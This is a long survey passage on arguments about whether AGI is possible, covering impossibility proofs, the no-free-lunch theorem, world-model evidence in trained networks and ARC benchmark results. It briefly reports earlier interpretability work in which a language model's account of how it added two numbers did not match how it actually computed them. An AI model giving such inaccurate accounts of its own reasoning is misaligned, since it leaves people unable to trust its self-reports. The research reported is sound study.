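LeCun and Byrnes think today's systems learn in the wrong way, but both expect some learning algorithm to succeed. Other sceptics argue that none will, whatever architecture or data structure it uses. Some rely on theorems about computation and learning, and others on the complexity of the brain.

### Dr. Ingenia's problem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it, and both are written as strings of bits. From these examples the engineer must find a program A, at most K bits long, that meets this condition with a probability of at least δ(n):

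Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, Bₛ is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s, and n is the maximum length of a situation in bits. A random choice would be human-like with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, and the program must beat that by a margin of ε(n). The margin can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose 100 of 1,000 behaviours would be human-like, n is 100 and the margin is 1/n². A random choice succeeds 10% of the time, so the program needs to succeed only 10.01% of the time. The required probability of finding such a program, δ(n), can be as small as the margin.

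The engineer also has data free of errors and bias, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented. Van Rooij and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that cognition is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. Even so, according to their theorem, no method can find one in polynomial time. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" whose resemblance to a human mind would break down under proper testing.

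### How the proof works

The proof relies on another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of pairs of an n-bit string x and a single bit y, with a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no program of that length can beat a coin toss by more than a minute amount. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, like exact inference in Bayesian networks, so there is almost certainly no fast method for it, even though the two cases are so different.

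Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, treating each x as a situation and each y as the correct behaviour. They would run the method many times and test each resulting program on fresh pairs. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect program would have to exist, because in the other case no program of that length could do so well. If it didn't, the other case would almost certainly be true. So if Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, there is no fast learning method.

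### Whose behaviour is it?

The pairs in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any source that a fast program could sample, not just from people, and the proof needs a learning method that works on all of these sources. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues use the same symbol, 𝒟, for human behaviour and for an arbitrary source. They have shown that no fast method can learn from every source, which theorists already knew in broad terms from Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. That result does not settle whether a fast method can learn from human behaviour, which is the source that matters.

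To show that the proof must be wrong, Guerzhoy replaces "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that nobody can train a computer to label those photographs, which researchers did in 2012. A similar substitution would make it impossible to learn the trivial task of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

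Van Rooij has answered on social media that the proof doesn't allow completely arbitrary sources, because a fast program must be able to sample them. Guerzhoy replies that this still allows many behaviors that no person would ever produce. For instance, a source could produce each y by applying to x a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse. Such a source is easy to sample but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to learn from.

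A better defence would be that people can do cryptographic calculations with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes cases as hard as these. Guerzhoy thinks the difficulty may disappear if the training data include the working as well as the answer. Without the working, the task could be like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key, which people can't do either. He also suspects that any algorithm of this kind that people use already exists as computer code, which a system could learn from. Van Rooij and Guest returned to the theorem in a 2026 article, but repeated its conclusion without discussing Guerzhoy's objection.

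The theorem's standard is low enough that we can compare existing systems with it, and van Rooij and colleagues claim that any AI produced in practice fails to meet it. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so a random guess at the next token in a text would be right less than 0.01% of the time. Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, so at predicting text, learning from examples beats chance by a factor of more than a thousand. Predicting text is only a small part of human behaviour, and a result at a single value of n can't refute a theorem about how difficulty grows with n.

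Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned. To repair the proof that no learning algorithm could suffice, someone would have to define human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and show that human behaviour in particular is hard to learn from.

### No free lunch

People sometimes use the no-free-lunch theorems to argue that a general learning algorithm is impossible. David Wolpert proved the version for learning in 1996. It shows that every learning algorithm, including the best neural network, does only as well as guessing on questions it hasn't seen, when results are averaged over every possible relation between questions and answers and each relation counts equally.

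An example with three mushrooms shows why. Each is either edible (E) or poisonous (P), so there are eight possible worlds. Two learners find out whether the first two mushrooms are edible, then predict whether the third is. The copier predicts that the third will be like the second, and the contrarian predicts the opposite.

| World | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| E E E | right | wrong |
| E E P | wrong | right |
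| E P E | wrong | right |
| E P P | right | wrong |
| P E E | right | wrong |
| P E P | wrong | right |
| P P E | wrong | right |
| P P P | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four of the eight worlds, and so is any other rule. Whatever the first two mushrooms turn out to be, two worlds remain, and the third mushroom is edible in one and poisonous in the other. A faster computer wouldn't help, because the first two mushrooms carry no information about the third.

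They do carry information if some worlds are more likely than others. If neighbouring mushrooms are of the same kind nine times in ten, the copier will be right 90% of the time and the contrarian 10%. A learner's inductive bias is its built-in assumptions about which worlds are likely. The theorem proves that every learner needs one, but it doesn't rule out a good one. Guerzhoy notes that a good model exists for any particular computable function.

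Counting all worlds equally gives nearly all the weight to worlds without any pattern. There are about a million strings of 20 bits, so a list with a yes-or-no answer for each takes about a million bits. Fewer than one in 10^300 of these lists could be produced by a program even 1,000 bits shorter than the list. In a typical world under this weighting, bread that nourished you yesterday would be as likely as not to poison you today, and brains would be useless. The theorem does not apply to Solomonoff's predictor, which gives more weight to worlds that short programs can generate.

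Guerzhoy, following David Hume, holds that learning from experience happens to work in our universe, though logic doesn't guarantee it. He accepts that nobody may ever find a suitable inductive bias for AGI. But evolution found one that was good enough for people, so the theorem can't rule out a machine having one.

### The brain as a complex system

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. In their view, the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system. This would require a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour, and they claim that no such model is possible for any complex system, including the brain.

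Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but say it is hard to use those laws to calculate what the brain will do. Averaging over time and space loses information that matters in a complex system, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Errors in a model also grow exponentially. If an error of one part in a billion doubled every second, it would be as large as the quantity being predicted after 30 seconds. Turbulence in a fluid is among the simplest complex systems, and mathematicians still can't predict it exactly. Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, and say that modelling the brain would take a greater discovery than calculus.

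In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) replies that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two meanings of "cannot". It may be true that nobody now knows how to model complex systems adequately. To show that nobody ever could, they would need a proof like Alan Turing's for the halting problem, which showed that a program able to tell whether any given program will eventually stop would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith give this as an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, but they have no such proof for the brain. They write about "known" and "existing" mathematics, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary advance. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

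He also doubts that AGI requires an exact model. A self-driving car has to be about as safe as a human driver, and human drivers don't predict traffic perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines and computers as complex systems too, yet engineers build both. Two old friends can hold a conversation even though neither can predict the other's next sentence. Likewise, an AGI would need abilities in the human range but wouldn't have to predict what any particular brain will do.

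Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a rough model may be good enough for driving but not for the open-ended situations that people deal with, above all conversation. They thought nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. Their book came out in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT. LLMs still make mistakes in long conversations, but they learned to converse from the kind of data that Landgrebe and Smith thought insufficient, without anyone having to write down a model of the brain. This is strong evidence against their claim about language, though it doesn't show that the same approach will work for every other human ability.

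### Who poses the problems

In *Some Things to Know About Achieving Artificial General Intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat (2025) argues more narrowly that current and foreseeable generative models carry an "anthropogenic debt", because people do most of the work credited to the machine. People choose the problem, put it in a form that a network can handle, design the network and collect the data. The computer then does a well-defined calculation, such as adjusting weights to reduce an error. In chess, for example, Shannon did much of the hard thinking when he described the game as a tree with a score at the end of each branch.

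Several results from 2026 fit this description. GPT-6 Astra solved the research problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, but mathematicians had written them and made sure the answers could be checked. Two other systems had more autonomy. H-JEPA set its own intermediate goals towards a destination its designers had chosen. Fan, Liu and colleagues let a model edit its own weights and decide what to change, but they supplied the problems and the rules for testing an edit.

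Roitblat is still right that people set these systems' final goals and decide how to score success, but people no longer specify all the steps in between. This reduced dependence on people is hard to reconcile with the idea that only people can formulate problems. People also do much of their work on problems that somebody else has set. But some jobs, such as running a research laboratory, consist largely of deciding what is worth working on, and a system that couldn't do this wouldn't be an AGI. Better evidence against Roitblat would be a system that regularly chose its own research questions and got results that specialists considered worthwhile.

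### Which budgets the arguments would rule out

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) classifies sceptical arguments by the limitation they invoke, such as uncomputability, intractability or unlearnability. More compute can overcome some of these limitations but not others. The table shows what each argument would establish if its critics were wrong.

| Argument | Unlimited compute | Physical or affordable compute |
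|---|---|---|
| Van Rooij and colleagues | AGI remains possible | Ruled out once situations are complex enough |
| No free lunch | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| Roitblat | Ruled out for present kinds of model | Ruled out for present kinds of model |

With unlimited compute, Dr. Ingenia could test every program of up to K bits on an enormous set of examples and keep the best. For limited compute, the theorem does not specify how many FLOP would be too few. It implies that the time required must eventually grow faster than any fixed power of n, but not whether this happens before situations become as complex as those people face. Even a corrected proof might therefore leave open whether a laboratory could get enough compute to build AGI.

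Landgrebe and Smith's claim is hardest to defend if compute is unlimited. As far as anyone knows, a large enough computer could approximate the physics of a brain as closely as required. Small errors would soon make the simulation behave differently from the original brain, but it could still work as a brain, just as a weather simulation that gets next month's storms wrong still produces realistic storms.

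## Whether trained networks contain models of the world

A network that predicts text well may have learned how the world the text describes works, or it may have learned an enormous number of shortcuts that happen to give the right answers. The difference matters to the argument about data structures because, if ordinary training already produces coherent world models, LeCun and others who want a new structure may be looking for something that networks already have.

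Some of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists learned simulators, video generators, and models that predict observations and actions together among the things researchers call world models, and adds that even a rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. A world model may leave out a great deal, but it must support predictions. Some of the evidence concerns something weaker, a record of the world's current state.

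Researchers test whether a network contains a model of the world in two ways, which could also be used to test whether a taxi driver has a map of the city in her head. One is to look for brain activity that tracks where she is, alter it, and see whether she turns somewhere else. The other is to close a road and see whether she finds another way. The first method is much easier with networks than with brains, because researchers can read and change every number inside a network.

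### A network that plays Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times, so a list of the moves so far doesn't directly show what colour each disc is now.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it each game as a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, with no description of the board. After training, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorization couldn't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they trained a new network without any games that began with one particular opening, about a quarter of all possible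 games.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. These probes predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty, and the best ones misclassified 1.7% of squares.

A probe is also trained, so it might have learned to work out the board from a list of moves preserved in the activations. To check, Li and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, and that probe was wrong about 26% of the time. Most of the information the original probe used must therefore have come from the network's training.

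Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the network might never use it. To test whether the network used it, the researchers altered the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, let the network finish, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions that legal games can reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the change had not affected its predictions. Across another 1,000 that no legal game can reach, it averaged 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The second result is more impressive, since the network had not been trained on any game that led to such a board.

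*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the discovery to hearing someone call out legal moves and then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the game. The intervention is like moving a seed and hearing the calls change.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues needed fairly powerful probes to find the board. A linear probe, which can only multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results, got at least 20% of squares wrong. They concluded that the network did not store the board in a simple form.

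Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the Othello-playing network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Earlier work had labelled the discs by colour. With the new labels, linear probes worked, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to control the network's moves.

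A small example shows why the labels matter. Suppose one activation is +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose another is +1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black whenever the two activations have the same sign.

| Owner | To move | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | black |
| +1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | +1 | white |
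| −1 | −1 | black |

No weighted sum can separate the black rows from the white ones, because both pairs add up to zero in each column. A linear probe for colour would therefore fail completely even on a network that had recorded the position perfectly, while a probe for ownership would need only the first column. The pattern is easy to see only in the right form, as with binary notation in Nim. A failed probe is thus weak evidence that a network lacks the information.

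Later researchers have mostly confirmed the finding. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), linear representations of the board appear even in single-layer transformers, and the network first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) raises the concern that the probing method produced some of the earlier results. It applies a different method to seven families of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and presents the results as more direct evidence that the models learn the board.

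There is strong evidence that the network learned a model of the board, but the board has 64 squares, the rules are fixed, and the network had 20 million random games to learn from.

### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. Their result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that an intelligent machine needs no such model, because the world is its own best model and the machine can keep looking at it.

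The theorem concerns agents that accept a goal made up of several steps and then choose actions. An agent has a failure rate of δ if its chance of reaching any goal of up to n steps is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ at 0.5, for instance, it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent would. The theorem shows that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out how its world behaves.

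Imagine a robot that throws balls at a basket and gets 30% of them in. An observer offers it a choice between two goals for its next 100 throws, either that at most r balls go in or that more than r do, and arranges things so that the robot's behaviour reveals its choice. If r is 10, a competent robot will choose "more than r", and if r is 60 it will choose "at most r". A perfect robot switches at about 30, the median number of successes. By raising r one step at a time and noting where the choice changes, the observer learns that the chance per throw is about 0.3. To choose well, the robot needs something equivalent to this probability, even though it never has to state it.

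For imperfect agents the estimate is rougher. If P is the true probability of an outcome, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.3 and δ at 0.5, the estimate is within about 9 percentage points for goals of 101 steps and within 1 point for goals of 10,001 steps. An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore know its world accurately, even if it often fails. It may still be ignorant about rare events. For an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, the same formula allows an error of 0.6 percentage points at 101 steps, so the agent might treat the outcome as impossible.

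Richens and colleagues tested the idea on a made-up world with 20 states and 5 actions. With more experience, the agent achieved longer goals, and the model they recovered from its choices became more accurate at about the rate the theorem predicts. They could recover the model even though the agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

The other assumptions are strict. The world must have finitely many states and unchanging rules, the agent must see the whole state and never act at random, and every state must be reachable from every other. A kitchen where a glass can break fails the last condition, because the glass can't be made whole again. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their world, and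 has weakened the requirement of generality.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only one-step goals. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover anything about the world's probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at such goals. Othello-GPT only has to produce a legal next move, so the theorem doesn't explain why it keeps a representation of the board.

The theorem can be applied to a particular AI system only after someone has shown that the system can reach the required range of goals. It also doesn't specify how the agent stores its model or whether the agent plans with it. A vastly larger version of Shannon's chess dictionary, with an entry for every goal and every history, would satisfy the theorem just as well as a short list of physical laws. The theorem therefore answers Brooks, but it doesn't show which data structures an agent needs.

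If a general agent must contain an accurate model of the world, training the agent takes at least as much compute as learning the model. Even learning that model may not be enough. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve new goals in a familiar world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but must know this to adapt to a changed world.

They also criticise probing because researchers have to train a probe on the right answers, which can make it unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. And they warn that inferring a world model from sensible behaviour after an intervention risks circularity, because such behaviour already presupposes a causal model. The warning has less force against Li and colleagues, who measured the network's behaviour after each change and could have found that the changes had no effect.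 Probing may have an advantage over the method of Richens and colleagues, which could fail on an agent that knows its world but plans badly, while a probe might still find what the agent knows.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Language models deal with far more than the 64 squares of a board, and with too many facts for anyone to train a probe for each. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a way to read many concepts at once in Anthropic's Claude models. The method calculates how a small change to the vector at one position in the text would change the model's probability of producing each word in its vocabulary, at that position or later, and averages the results over a thousand prompts. This gives each word a direction in the space of vectors. A strong activation along the "spider" direction means that the model is more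 likely to produce the word "spider", even if it never does.

One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answered 8 without mentioning any animal, but "spider" appeared in its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "spider" and "ant" components of the vector and changed nothing else, Claude answered 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

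Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that Claude identifies the animal first and then looks up how many legs it has. If the "spider" direction simply contained some "eight", so that the swap changed the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

The experiment most relevant to the debate about world models, reported in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), tested whether different operations read the same representation. Claude completed sentences about the capital of France, its language and its continent. Replacing "France" with "China" in Claude's internal representation, using the same edit each time, changed the answers to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. The paper argues that if Claude had kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit would have changed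 at most one answer.

The swap worked less reliably across a wider set of countries, months, animals and numbers. It gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures came where the original concept had been only weakly active, so Claude may do some of this computation elsewhere, or the lens may have missed the form in which Claude stores the concept.

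Gurnee and colleagues call this set of representations a workspace, after a theory of how the brain shares information between specialised systems. It holds roughly 25 active words at a time and accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations. When they suppressed its most active contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its score on questions with a hidden step fell to nearly zero. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

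Anthropic built both the models and the measuring tool, so independent checks matter. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a collection of invited responses, reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache also give a reason not to simply ask a model how it reached an answer. In earlier work by Anthropic, a language model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so.

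Finding the right concepts falls short of finding a world model, because the lens gives only an unordered list. It can show "spider", "legs" and "eight" but not how Claude has connected them, and it couldn't distinguish a glass on a table from a table on a glass. Gurnee and colleagues think there may well be further structure that the lens can't detect.

### Directions from an impossible map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues published the best-known evidence against trained networks containing models of the world, in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Given a start and a destination, the networks almost always produced legal turns and arrived. A probe could also recover the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

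Making legal moves is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, no column can fill up before the 1,000th move, so a program that picks columns at random will make 1,000 legal moves in a row without keeping track of anything.

Vafa and colleagues therefore checked for consistency. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a network should allow the same onward directions after either one. A network trained on the shortest routes between points met this standard only about a tenth of the time. When they drew the street map that best fitted its directions, the map included streets that don't exist, at physically impossible angles, some of them passing over others.

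This didn't show as long as the network chose the route. The researchers then forced it to make a different legal turn 1% of the time, as if a road were closed, and its success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. If a typical journey has 40 turns, about a third of journeys would include at least one forced turn, so a single forced turn was usually enough to get the taxi lost.

This is the clearest case of the two methods disagreeing about one network. The probe could nearly always recover the network's location, but after detours the network often failed to find a route from there. Failing a behavioural test doesn't by itself prove that the map is wrong, since a driver with a perfect map might fail after a detour because she is bad at planning. Here, the inconsistent continuations make a bad map the likelier explanation.

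Networks trained on random walks through the city did much better on both the consistency tests and the detours. In Othello, likewise, a network trained on random games passed the consistency tests, but one trained on championship games failed them, although nearly all its moves were legal. Li and colleagues had seen a sign of this in 2022, when their probes made several times as many errors on the championship network as on the one trained on random games.

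### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what force kept it in its orbit. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation described that force and also explained falling apples and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and another group of colleagues asked whether a transformer trained on orbits learns Newton's law.

Researchers trained a neural network on millions of simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then briefly trained it on a related task, predicting the force on each planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have learned this easily, because the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them. But the trained network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fit its predictions,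 they got a nonsensical law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

They also gave some of the forces to leading language models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, and asked them to predict the rest. Those predictions didn't follow Newton's law either, though it must have appeared thousands of times in the models' training data.

One fair objection is that a network can predict orbits without modelling forces, because a planet that has traced part of an ellipse will trace the rest. The network therefore learned what its training rewarded. A language model that fails to apply Newton's law to an unlabelled table of numbers may also apply it well when somebody mentions gravity. But physicists are valuable largely because they can recognise that the law applies without being told.

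The method used here measures a network's inductive bias. In Othello, it showed that networks tended to treat two different boards as the same if they allowed the same legal moves. The networks had learned what they needed to choose the next move, but had learned less about discs that didn't immediately affect it.

### Two ways to draw a skull

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made a more general criticism in 2025, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They compared pairs of small networks that produce the same picture, such as a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its brightness. One network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. They trained the other network in the usual way to copy the finished picture.

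The two networks produced nearly identical pictures but represented them differently. In the bred network, changing a single weight might open the skull's mouth or close an eye, and the left and right sides changed together. In the trained network, most changes only warped the picture. Kumar and colleagues call its representation fractured, because it stores one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

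Testing the output on the original picture could not reveal the difference. The difference would matter if someone wanted to generate a new skull with its mouth open or have the network keep learning.

These networks are tiny, and the experiments covered only a few pictures. The comparison is also uneven, because visitors to Picbreeder repeatedly chose among variations on a picture, which favours networks that vary in sensible ways, whereas the trained network had a single fixed target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large models have the same defect, but they can't establish this from their experiments. If they are right, adding compute to the usual training might improve a network's output without repairing its internal representation.

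### Why both sets of findings can be true

The theorem and the taxi experiment are consistent. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can reach a wide range of goals has an accurate model, so an agent with a badly inaccurate model must fail at some goals. Vafa and colleagues found a network with a badly inaccurate map, and it failed when it had to take detours.

Training rewards a network only for being right on its data, so it doesn't reward consistency between two parts of the network's knowledge that are never used together. For example, the shortest route to an airport rarely doubles back, so training only on shortest routes does little to teach a network how the streets behind a traveler relate to the streets ahead. If a few local rules give the right answers, the network can learn just those rules.

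Othello-GPT itself may work this way. The 2024 post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* concludes, from a detailed study of the network, that it updates its internal board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares in a particular situation. The resulting board is accurate, and the interventions showed that the network uses it. But the network seems to lack a single general rule for flipping discs, which a child can learn quickly and apply straight away to a board of 100 squares.

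Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude, a much larger model. They gave it passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its workspace. When asked which language the passage was in, Claude then answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Claude also counted the characters in a line one way when asked for the count and another way when it only had to decide where to break the line. Changing the first count had no effect on the second.

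So Claude seems to hold the same fact in at least two forms, one for answering questions and reasoning and another for routine writing. They normally agree because both come from the same text, and they contradicted each other here only because the researchers had edited one of them. People can be similarly inconsistent, as when a fluent speaker follows a grammar rule for years but states it wrongly. Still, correcting a fact in one form may leave it uncorrected in another, which is a problem for a system that has to revise what it knows.

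Whether a network has a world model therefore depends partly on how far its local models agree with one another, and that can differ from subject to subject within the same network. On the evidence so far, agreement depends more on variety in the training data than on the network's size. Manhattan has only a few thousand intersections, and the smaller of the taxi networks had nearly 90 million parameters, so it had enough room for a map. The networks trained on random journeys formed better maps, although they were also trained on far more journeys.

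This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of scaling. Laboratories now train models by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks with many steps, and the theorem suggests that a model would have to form a more accurate picture of the world to become good at all of them. But it is difficult to get enough varied tasks. Vafa and colleagues could generate as many random journeys as they liked because they had a correct map of Manhattan, and nobody has an equivalent map of an economy or a cell.

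## Whether AI systems can build new representations for unfamiliar problems

Claude needed the idea of a spider to work out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, but it had learned about spiders in training. An unfamiliar problem may need an idea that the system doesn't have yet. A first-time Nim player can know all the rules, and so have a perfect model of the game, without thinking to write the pile sizes in binary. To solve such a problem, a system has to invent a concept, store it where it can find it again, and use it to search for a solution.

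If AI systems can build new representations for unfamiliar problems, it matters less that nobody knows the right data structures, because the systems could build them. Most of the measured evidence comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a series of puzzle tests that Chollet began in 2019.

### Skill for a given amount of experience

Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights, each task that the system masters contributes

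difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is greater when the solution has less in common with the system's training. If two people reach the same level at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 50,000, the first is more intelligent by this measure, unless she started with more relevant knowledge. A chess engine trained on millions of games could beat both and still score very low.

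ARC puzzles are meant to need little prior knowledge and to allow little practice. Each one has a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One typical rule, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), is to remove everything except the largest structure. A puzzle with this rule might look like this:

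| | Shapes in the first grid | Second grid |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue, 9 cells; red, 4 cells | Blue shape only |
| Example 2 | Red, 7 cells; blue, 5 cells | Red shape only |
| Example 3 | Green, 6 cells; two blue shapes, 4 cells each | Green shape only |
| Test | Yellow, 5 cells; three red shapes, 3 cells each | ? |

"Keep the blue shape" fits the first example and fails the second. "Keep the most common colour" fits the first two and fails the third, which has eight blue cells and only six green ones. The answer to the test is the yellow shape.

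The table lists the shapes, which makes the puzzle look easier than it is for a machine. The grid contains only coloured cells, with nothing to mark which ones belong together. Once a program has a function for finding shapes (groups of touching cells of one colour), it only has to pick the largest shape and draw it alone.

### From enumerating programs to o3

The first ARC competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written functions (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If a library has 100 such functions, there are a million possible chains of three, and a computer can quickly test them all on a puzzle's examples. But if one of the three steps is finding shapes, and the library has no function for that, building one from the other functions might take 12 steps. The solution then has 14 steps,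 and the number of candidates grows to 10^28. The same exponential growth makes Levin search impractical. The method therefore worked mainly on puzzles whose concepts the programmers had already put into the library.

An LLM doesn't need the library, because it was trained on a great deal of code. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle, including revisions of the more promising ones. He ran them on the examples and kept those that produced the right grids. This solved about half of a set of public puzzles and a little over 40% of a set that had not been published. Nearly all the programs for a typical puzzle were wrong, but the LLM's training had guided the search well enough to solve these puzzles with about 8,000 attempts each, a tiny number next to 10^28.

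Competitors that year also used test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. This method reached 53.5% on the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. ARC Prize first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, then raised its estimate to about $200. Chollet suggested that o3 was in effect searching through programs too, written as chains of reasoning in ordinary language. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, so some people doubted how unfamiliar the test had been.

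ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning depends on context. People need about 300 seconds to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-5.6 also passed 90% on both versions that month, at a cost per puzzle that Alberto calls negligible in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

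Results from some much smaller systems suggest that ARC-AGI-1 required less invention than its designers hoped. Cognizant trained a 75-million-parameter network from scratch on only ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, and training and testing together took a little over four hours on one H100 chip. Vakde describes an even cheaper network in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* and remarks that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles. If so, a system can do well by recognising and recombining familiar concepts. On ARC-AGI-2 the two networks scored only about 17% and 7%, so what they had learned did not carry over well to longer combinations of concepts.

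### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. The player gets no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine mechanisms from earlier ones. In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target, and turns it by touching a moving marker before the energy runs out.

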